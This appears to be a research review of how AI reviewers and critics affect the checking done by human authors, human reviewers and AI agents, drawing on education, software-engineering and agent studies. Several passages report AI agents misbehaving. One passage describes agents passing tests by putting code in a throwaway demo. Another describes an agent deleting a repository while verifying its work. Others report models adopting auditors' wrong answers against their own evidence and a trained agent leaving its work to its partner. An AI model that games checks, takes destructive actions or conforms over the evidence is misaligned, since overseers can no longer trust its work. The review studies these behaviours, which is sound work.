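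Longer studies in real courses have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version of the AI designed to act more like a tutor did less harm. But Chen, Judicke and colleagues (*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, 2026) detected no harm in a university course on mathematical proof. They gave 75 students early access to AI help and made another 78 wait. The students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but the two groups did about equally well on the next exam, taken without AI.

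So the AI improved the students' homework but had no apparent effect, good or bad, on their exam results. However, the contrast between the groups may have been weak, because the course let students use other resources for their homework, so those who were waiting could have used a different chatbot.

Some education researchers call it "metacognitive laziness" when people leave an AI to do the planning and self-monitoring that learning requires. In an essay-writing experiment that raised this concern, students who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than students with other kinds of support, but didn't gain significantly more knowledge. They were just as motivated, so "laziness" may be unfair. But they worked differently, and they couldn't tell from their better essays that they hadn't learned more than the others.

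### Can feedback stop people noticing their own errors?

Most of these learners had an AI that could do the work for them, whereas a reviewer only comments on work the author has already done. Research on how people learn movements suggests that a reviewer could still weaken the author's ability to find errors. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed that frequent outside feedback guides learners to the right movement but stops them from using their own error signals, an idea that became known as the guidance hypothesis.

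Someone learning to throw a ball at a target they can't see can correct each throw using a coach's report of how far the last one missed, without ever noticing what a bad throw feels like. If the coach reports on only half the throws, the learner has to judge the others by feel. The hypothesis predicts that reports on every throw will lead to better throws during practice but worse ones after the coach leaves. By analogy, a programmer who gets an AI's comments on every change might never develop a sense of when their own code is likely to be wrong.

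A later meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues found only weak support for the influential claim that people learn better with less frequent feedback. Writing and programming also differ from throwing, because an author can reread a draft after seeing the comments, while the feel of a throw is gone in a moment. A team therefore has no strong reason to expect its authors to stay better at finding their own errors if the AI reviews only every second change.

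Chen and colleagues' course allows a more direct comparison because it had two AI tools. One was a chatbot that students could question freely. The other worked like a reviewer, commenting on particular passages of a proof after students submitted their own attempt. Once everyone had access to both, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam. Use of the reviewing tool was not associated with lower scores.

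That is mildly reassuring about reviewers, but the students chose which tool to use and how much. Those with less confidence in their abilities used the chatbot more, and some may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and confidence, but that can't remove every difference between the students.

Shen and Tamkin's results hint that relying on AI to find errors may weaken people's ability to find their own. The four programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code or confirm that it was right averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest of any group. They also took the longest, at 31 minutes. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, these groups are very small and Shen and Tamkin didn't formally test the differences. People who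 find a library confusing will also ask for more help with their errors, so the help may not have caused the low scores.

The effect of AI feedback may also depend on the person and on who decides when it appears. Dai and colleagues ran two five-week trials with 387 high school physics students. When students could ask for AI help whenever they wanted, high achievers did better in physics without losing autonomy, but low achievers became less autonomous. When the researchers made an AI system compulsory, its hints helped low achievers learn more physics. High achievers made no significant gains and became worse at managing their own learning.

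## What happens to human checking in organisations that adopt AI review?

People check a smaller share of the work, at least in software, where most of the evidence comes from. At one company that adopted AI review, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. But the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, so people were reviewing more changes in total. In most field studies, it's hard to separate the effect of AI review from the effect of the AI-written code that arrived at the same time. The records also begin when the author submits the work, so they don't show how carefully the author checked it first.

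### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes added to the codebase) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The table's figures for output and size start from the first four months of 2025.

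| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

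The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each person had kept reviewing at the same rate, people would have covered only about 43% of pull requests by the end, so the typical reviewer was doing more reviews. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

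The share of reviews with comments could have fallen without reviewers relaxing because an AI was also checking. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, having 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests would have lowered the share from 39% to about 19%, close to the actual 21%. Reviewers may still have relaxed, because without the AI they might have insisted on commenting more, or the company might have had to slow down. An approval without comments could also be anything from a careful reading that found no problems to a quick click.

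Managers made part of the change deliberately when, late in the period, they began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least about 66 hours from first edit to merge. This delay then shrank, but among pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had caught up by sending fewer changes to human reviewers, who weren't getting through them any faster.

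Human reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. But everyone got the AI reviewer at about the same time, so there was no group without it to compare against. He and colleagues therefore describe the decline in human review but don't estimate how much of it AI review caused.

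The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not just fixing more bugs.

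Damage that took longer to appear could still have gone unnoticed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold as developers used more AI, while total pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. Reverts happen only after someone has noticed a problem, so they are a poor substitute for a count of escaped errors. Few respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track that count.

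### Open-source projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer

Projects that adopt AI review at different times allow a better comparison. In February 2025, GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's AI reviewer, which comments on a pull request before a person decides whether to merge it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tracked 2,591 maintainers, the people who make those decisions, on popular Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. Of these, 689 began using Copilot's reviewer and 1,902 never did.

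For maintainers who adopted the AI reviewer in a given month, Xu and colleagues compared the change in workload afterwards with the change over the same months for maintainers who hadn't adopted it. They then averaged the results across all starting months. Subtracting the other maintainers' change removes anything that affected everyone, such as the general spread of AI coding tools.

The coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of a monthly count plus one. The coefficient for the number of pull requests a maintainer reviewed was 0.099, which means that the count plus one rose by about 10%. A maintainer who would have reviewed two pull requests in a month would have reviewed about 2.3, and one who would have reviewed twenty would have reviewed about 22. The coefficient for review comments per pull request was 0.131, or about 14%, but the definition of a comment doesn't exclude Copilot's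 own, so maintainers may not have written any more comments themselves.

Maintainers did more reviewing after they adopted the AI, which you wouldn't expect if they were leaving the job to it. The extra work came from both people and automated accounts. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below those in the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules to make routine updates, kept growing.

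People also submitted smaller changes, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files. The number of commits (saved sets of edits) fell by about 16%. If people had left their bugs for Copilot to find, they would normally have needed extra commits to fix them. The drop is weak evidence against that kind of reliance, though smaller changes need fewer commits anyway.

At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but it could also mean that maintainers looked less closely once Copilot had commented. Pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them. The comparison group for both estimates includes pull requests from both people and automated accounts, so neither estimate isolates the effect of Copilot's review.

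The main weakness is that maintainers chose when to adopt AI review. If some adopted it because submissions were already surging, the AI would appear to have caused the surge. Xu and colleagues tried a second method, based on the share of each maintainer's pull requests that Copilot reviewed, and report that it supports their results. But its estimate for submissions from people is 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234. They mark this as highly significant, although it would normally be far from statistically significant.

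### Fewer comments per line in AI research code

Human reviewers of open AI research code now write far fewer comments per line than they did in early 2024. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

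In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with detectable signs of AI authorship and to 46% for the rest. Yet people kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests without such signs.

This decline could have happened even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024. If that contributor had received the same number of comments in both quarters, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, slightly below what Bodkin and colleagues measured. They also counted automatically generated files, which may need little discussion.

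Human review became rarer for the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but later reviewed fewer than 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. None of these comparisons separates projects that used an AI reviewer from those that didn't, so they are better evidence about the growing volume of code than about AI review.

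Counting human comments can also overstate how much people are checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by AI agents with 5,574 by people in the same public repositories. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people. But 26% of the human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as to fix something or run the tests, compared with fewer than 2% on the pull requests by people.

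These participation rates are much lower than the 80% that Bodkin and colleagues found, partly because Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, while Bodkin and colleagues count a silent approval as a review. A team comparing its own figures with either study needs to know which definition it is using.

### What people and AI reviewers notice

A decline in human review would matter less if AI reviewers noticed the same problems as people. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested this on 2,870 pull requests from an April 2026 snapshot of public code. The pull requests changed plain-text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Only 28% received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions.

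The table shows what share of each group's comments raised a given kind of problem.

| Problem | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A statement is factually wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is too trivial to include | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule may not be justified at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Spelling, formatting or structure | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Conflict with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
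| A command or link won't work | 5.1% | 8.2% |

The AI reviewers mostly raised problems that someone could confirm from the files themselves. People more often drew on what they knew about the project, such as which instructions it needed. In one case, a person pointed out that the instructions mentioned a folder that didn't exist, but an AI tool that Yang and colleagues later tested on the same change praised the file for getting the folder structure right.

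People and AI both reviewed 139 pull requests that contained AI-written instructions. In 109 of them, the AI missed at least one substantive problem that a person raised. Yang and colleagues don't report in how many pull requests a person missed something the AI raised, so this doesn't show that people were better reviewers overall.

Yang and colleagues then asked three AI tools to review 446 of the pull requests, with access to the full project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these pull requests. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. Many of the concerns that all three tools missed seem to have mattered, because the pull requests' authors acted on 71% of those whose outcome was known. However, Yang and colleagues had used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid, which pushes this figure up.

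The low scores partly reflect a demanding test, which gave a tool credit only for raising the same concern as a person. About a third of the Codex reviews were also very short, so longer reviews might have found more. Instruction files are unusually hard for AI to review, because no test can show whether a rule is worth having. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on ordinary code in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems, and another in which the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%.

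Human reviewers don't often raise the same points as each other either. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. A second human reviewer raised about 26% of the first one's points, and a single AI raised about 27% of them.

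About 26% of the AI models' points (confidence interval 16% to 35%) raised problems that none of the journals' reviewers had mentioned. The scientists judged 82% of these points correct and rated almost half as correct, highly significant and well supported. Overall, they judged 82% to 86% of AI points correct, compared with 92% of those from each paper's best human reviewer, but they rated the AI's correct points as more significant.

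A paper would therefore lose little if an AI replaced one human reviewer, but much more if AI replaced them all. Together, the three AI models raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points, partly because they often repeated one another. Two AI reviews overlapped about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviews. The models were limited to five points per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine, so longer AI reviews might have covered more. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages may no longer hold.

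The software company did some of both. By the end, 68% of its pull requests had a human review and 84% had an AI review, so at least 52% had both. Those changes may have been better checked than before, provided that the human reviewers didn't let the AI's comments narrow their search. But 32% had no human review, up from 11%, and these were the most exposed to problems that only people notice.

### Did AI review make people less careful?

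Reviewers blame the growing workload for less thorough reviews, but many also worry about relying on AI. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in July and August 2026, nearly all of whom had seen an AI review bot at work. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said this happened less often. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. One interviewee said that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

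Of the reviewers asked about AI review, 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Newman and colleagues didn't test the reviews, so they can't show which impression was right. About 9% of the people they contacted responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so.

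Developers who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded people turn to AI for help. Similarly, a shortage of reviewers may lead an organisation to adopt AI review and also cause the decline in its human checking.

The evidence about authors is more indirect. He and colleagues recorded the time from an author's first commit to the opening of the pull request, which includes any self-check. This interval was about 3% shorter for AI-written pull requests than for others of similar size by the same author in the same month. But the interval also includes time spent writing, so faster writing alone could explain the difference.

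Reviewers can sometimes tell that an author hasn't looked closely at their own change. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee had heard authors say "AI just did this and I left it like that". Developers were evenly split on whether pull requests now lacked evidence of adequate testing more often (34%) or less often (34%).

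An author who can't explain a change probably hasn't checked it well, but the reason may be that an AI wrote the change rather than that an AI will review it. The projects that Xu and colleagues studied could help separate these explanations, since some adopted Copilot's reviewer and others didn't, but someone would have to count the errors in the original submissions.

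## Do AI agents check less when something else checks for them?

Few researchers have studied this question, and nobody has shown that AI agents check less when something else checks for them. In the most direct experiment, telling a model that an auditor would correct its errors barely changed its accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. Agents check less when they read that the work is probably right. In another experiment, a Claude reviewer mostly stopped checking when its prompt understated the drafter's error rate. Agents also miss many of their own errors when nothing else is checking, so a separate critic usually improves their work.

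### What dependence could mean for an agent

An agent can't get rusty. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while it works. After a thousand reviewed pull requests, it is as able to find a bug as it was before the first one. It could still depend on a reviewer for other reasons:

- Its instructions may mention that a critic will check the work, and it may respond by checking less. That would be withheld effort, and deleting the sentence should reverse it.
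- Its agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and checks, may leave the checking to a critic. That would be a division of labour, chosen by the developer and not by the agent.
- It may have trained alongside a critic that always supplied the correction. It might then never have learned to find its own errors, like the programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant.

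Researchers have tested how models respond when told about a reviewer, but only on one artificial task. They have also measured how much a critic improves a harness, but not whether it makes the agent check less. No study seems to have measured how well a model checks its own work after training with a critic, although several training experiments come close.

### How well agents check their own work

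Agents rarely check each change as they make it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded how seven coding models worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Depending on the model, agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. Counting checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3% to 16.5%.

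However, agents nearly always check their work at the end. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on a version of the same benchmark and found that they checked their work after reaching a complete solution 99.5% of the time. An agent that edits a dozen times and then runs one test would score badly on the earlier measure but perfectly on this one.

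Luo and colleagues also tested whether the checks worked. They used AI judges to find the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official grader. Replaying the commands recovered the agent's work before it made corrections, a version that most workplaces don't keep.

The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected, so about three in ten wrong solutions were fixed. When a check reported an error, it was correct 93% of the time. A pass was much less reliable, since only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct.

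Repair matters because the formula for escaped errors assumes that every error found gets fixed. For these agents, a 61% catch rate stopped only as many errors as a catch rate of about 30% would have if every error found had been fixed.

*FeatureArc* (2026) gives a similar figure for software that agents build up over several stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, 52.7% also passed hidden tests of the new feature. After a failed stage, that share fell to 24.5%, and in 94.9% of such cases the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents often had the information they needed. In 34 of 60 sampled stages, the first expectation that the agent's work failed to meet was written explicitly in the specifications. When a final self-test failed, the agents usually dismissed the result.

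These misses happen partly because agents tend to test the cases they already had in mind, which *VerifierBench* (2026) calls "confirmatory self-testing". Its agents wrote programs to judge other agents' solutions, and some of those programs contained requirements that the task didn't justify. In eight of 16 such programs, the agent had tried its program only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement, so more tests of the same kind would also have passed.

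### Can models correct their own reasoning now?

Doubts about self-checking go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. A model that misunderstood a problem may well misunderstand it again when checking its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own feedback can't fill that gap.

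Rereading a finished answer still doesn't seem to work well. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for improvements to an agent's harness. During development, it tried auditors that re-examined every finished answer. On one test of agents' memory, the auditors spoiled nine correct answers and fixed five wrong ones, and on another they spoiled six and fixed two. The system dropped them and kept only checks made before the answer was finished, such as comparing a note with its source before saving it. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the 2023 result.

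Agents can now gather new evidence about their work, for example by running a program and seeing it crash, whereas a model that only rereads its proof gets no new information. In the study by Luo and colleagues, agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. This doesn't contradict the 2023 paper, which was about correction without outside feedback.

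Developers can also train models to check. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observed that a model can often find the flaw in a solution if it sees the correct one, so they trained the model to give the same feedback without seeing the correct solution. On science problems it had never solved in earlier attempts, a small open model got 1.5% right without feedback, 2.1% with feedback from its untrained version, and 21.0% with feedback from the trained version.

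### What a separate critic adds

A developer who wants more checking can ask the agent for it or bring in a critic. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of doing this, which they grouped into four layers according to when the check happens and who does it:

- Initial instructions tell the agent at the start to run its work, inspect the output and fix any defects.
- Reminders arrive while the agent is working, either after an edit or a few turns later.
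- Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect its changes or run checks, and others reject the work and tell it to continue.
- Independent review sends the work to a separate critic, which starts afresh and returns its findings for the agent to act on.

The seven models worked on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to resolve real issues in software projects. Without any of these additions, they solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, across the designs in each layer, and gives costs as multiples of the cost without any addition.

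| Layer | Terminal-Bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench gain | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

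Reminders made agents check much more often. When reminded after an edit, they ran a recognised check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. So the low rate of checking after edits was a habit that one message could change. But the extra checks often didn't test what mattered. In one task, an agent confirmed that a document compiled but didn't notice that it had made word changes that were forbidden.

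Checking again could also do damage. In a code deployment task, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. That removed a component it needed, and the agent failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

A gate that only prompted the agent to inspect its changes added less than one point on either benchmark, which fits the evidence on rereading. Rejecting the work added more, because agents then continued for a dozen or more steps and usually changed something, but those extra steps were expensive. The best rejection design matched the critics on SWE-bench Verified but cost about one and a half times as much.

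The critic's advantage seems to come from trying cases that the agent didn't. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python and tested it with valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a transaction that took a balance below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original had no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed.

The critics helped some models much more than others. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points on SWE-bench Verified, which raised the overall average. The other six models gained an average of 1.9 to 4.8 points. With so few tasks and three attempts at each, one extra success moves a model's score by about a point, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

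The critics did best on work that is hard to test automatically. Zhang and colleagues also set 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, and asked people to compare the results without knowing which design had produced them. Work done with critics won by a net 13 to 24 percentage points over work done without any additions, while work from the self-checking designs ranged from 3.2 points worse to 2.7 points better.

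In half of their designs, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic the full record of what the agent had done. In all of them, the critic had the task and the agent's changes, and it could run its own checks but not edit the work. On Terminal-Bench, the gain averaged 9.0 points with the record and 6.4 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, it averaged 5.0 with the record and 5.9 without it, and critics without the record also did better on the visual tasks. The record raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. There was no consistent difference between critics that worked only from the task's requirements and those that also examined the agent's claims. Seeing an earlier checker's findings can narrow a person's search, but these results show no clear sign of that in AI critics.

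More review helped a little. The models solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one critic, 65.8% with four critics working separately, and 66.1% with four successive rounds of review. A critic can also help an agent that has stopped improving through training. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), researchers trained a small model to answer questions until its progress levelled off, then trained a critic to advise it, which raised the model's success rate from 49.7% to 63.6%.

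None of this shows whether agents check less when they have a critic. Zhang and colleagues reported how often agents checked their work, but only for designs without a critic. The critics were also added to whatever checking the agents already did. To measure dependence, researchers would have to tell half of the agents in advance that a critic would review their work, then compare what the two groups first submitted.

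### Telling a model that others will check

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) came closest to that experiment. Shehata and Li told three models that a team of AI auditors would evaluate their answers and correct any logical errors. The auditors didn't exist, but the prompt named the model supposedly behind each one. Shehata and Li varied the number of auditors from none to five.

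The task was to find an ID number by linking three facts scattered among computer log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong ID near the start, presented as an unverified guess. Shehata and Li added background text from three benchmarks to vary the difficulty, but didn't use the benchmarks' questions. They ran 22,500 trials.

The prompt included the auditors' opinion only when it mentioned two or more of them, in which case it stated that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong ID. Shehata and Li measured loafing as the share of trials in which the model adopted the wrong ID as its final answer. The judge was a model from another company that wasn't shown how many auditors the prompt had mentioned. An answer counted as correct if it included the right ID and didn't adopt the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

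| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no opinion given | Two auditors, agreed on the wrong ID | Five auditors, agreed on the wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
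| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

Only the second column of results tests whether a model takes less care because an auditor will check its work. In eight of the nine rows, adding one auditor changed accuracy by four points or less. Shehata and Li conclude that an auditor's presence doesn't cause the collapse.

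The exception is GPT-5.4, which fell from 98% to 25% with the Multi-Challenge text. It adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those trials, so in most of its failures it left out the right ID without adopting the wrong one. Of all the results in the experiment, this one looks most like withheld effort. But a model can find an answer without writing it down, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 searched less or reported less.

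The larger drops came when the auditors supposedly agreed on a wrong answer, and these are closer to conformity than to loafing. With the SWE-bench text and two auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID in 74% of trials. Its written reasoning still cited much of the evidence for the right one, which suggests that it often did the work and then gave the answer it believed the auditors wanted. If the models had been loafing, accuracy should also have kept falling as the team grew, but in five of the six affected rows it was higher with five auditors than with two. Shehata and Li never told a model about several auditors without also giving it their wrong answer, so they can't separate the effect of the auditors' presence from the effect of their answer.

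Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong ID, no matter how many auditors the prompt described. Any tendency to go along with reviewers therefore depends on the model, and newer models may behave differently from all three.

Agents that can see the check can also work to pass it instead of completing the task. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked coding agents to build a software library, a package of code for other programs to use. Agents without access to the tests built less of the library than the request called for. Agents that could run the tests passed them by putting the necessary code into a throwaway demo, and left the library unused or missing. A team that gives its agent the reviewer's exact checklist may get work that satisfies the checklist but leaves out most of what the team wanted.

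### When a reviewer believes the drafter is reliable

An agent's checking depends heavily on how likely it thinks an error is. Lijo tested this to see whether his model of checking holds for AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, which the reviewer could look up one at a time. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

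When the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic almost exactly. It checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews when the rate was 2%, and checked every figure in every review when the rate was 10% or higher. It seldom checked only a few figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, but told it that the drafter's error rate was 3% instead of 30%. It looked up about seven fewer figures per draft than when it had the true rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it checked nothing. Nine of the 12 wrong figures remained in the finished briefs, so 22.5% of the briefs contained an error, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

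By the time values in the prompt, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. The loss came entirely from lines the reviewer didn't look up, because whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, people kept looking at the boards but missed the defects.

In another set of reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs went out with an error. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which warning about misleading information did not restore detection, but removing it did.

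Given the costs it was told, the reviewer would have been right to skip the checks if the true error rate had been 3%. Lijo tested only one model and stated the costs in its prompt, so a reviewer that isn't told the costs might behave differently. He also tested a reviewer's trust in a drafter, whereas an author has to decide whether to trust the reviewer. An author agent that reads "the critic catches 95% of errors" might make the same calculation and hand over its draft unchecked, but nobody seems to have tested this.

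### Teams with a faulty member

An agent that trusts its teammates might also fail to notice when one of them stops doing its job. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this with teams of four AI agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agents divided the work of making soup and talked in a shared chat while they played. In most games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It would promise to do one job and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places.

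The other agents usually worked out who was responsible. In 88% to 97% of games, depending on the type of misbehaviour, at least one message directed a correction at the faulty agent. Fixing the problem was harder because the team couldn't change the faulty agent's behaviour and had to work around it. Teams recovered most clearly from broken promises. They noticed misplaced ingredients much later, and Heo and colleagues couldn't detect a reliable recovery from that problem.

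Heo and colleagues think recovery depends on whether a single message both names the faulty agent and describes what went wrong. At least one message did both in 61% of games with broken promises and in 31% of games with misplaced ingredients. But broken promises are also easier to see and work around, so the messages may not have caused the recovery.

In some games, agents were told to watch one another more closely and identify who was causing any breakdown. This helped with the misplaced ingredients, but it cut the performance of teams with no faulty member by 37.5%. These results aren't evidence of loafing, because the faulty agents were following instructions to misbehave and weren't relying on anyone else's checks.

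### Training with a critic in the loop

An agent could lose the ability to check its work, or fail to acquire it, only during training. Wu and Raghunathan ran the closest thing to a withdrawal test. They took a model that ordinary training could no longer improve and trained it further on hard mathematics problems, with a critic commenting after each attempt. The reward depended only on the final answer. They point out that the model could have earned it by making a poor first attempt and relying on the critic's comments to correct it.

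Instead, the model got better at solving problems without a critic. Its first attempts solved 47.7% of the hard problems, up from 36.7% before this training, and 14.7% of the hardest, up from 10.7%. Additional ordinary training produced no gain, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. First attempts improved almost as much when the model gave itself the feedback during training, which suggests the benefit came more from practising revision than from having a separate critic find the errors.

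This is good evidence against one kind of dependence, but it measures the model's ability to solve problems rather than to find its own mistakes. *PATS* (2026) reports a similar result for a different aid. A small model trained with written advice did better after the advice was removed than a model that had never had it.

Training can also teach a model to do the checking itself. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a solution and a stronger one take over to check and repair it. They then trained the smaller model to imitate only what the stronger one did after taking over. Success rates on Terminal-Bench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. First solutions also improved, by an average of 5.5 points, although the models had not been trained to write them.

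One experiment did produce an agent that left the work to its partner. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two agents together, one to plan and monitor and the other to carry out the reasoning, with a shared reward for the final answer. As training went on, the reasoning agent increasingly sent blank messages or copied its partner. The researchers confirmed this by hiding each agent's messages from the next step and measuring how much that step changed. Hiding the reasoning agent's messages made much less difference later in training.

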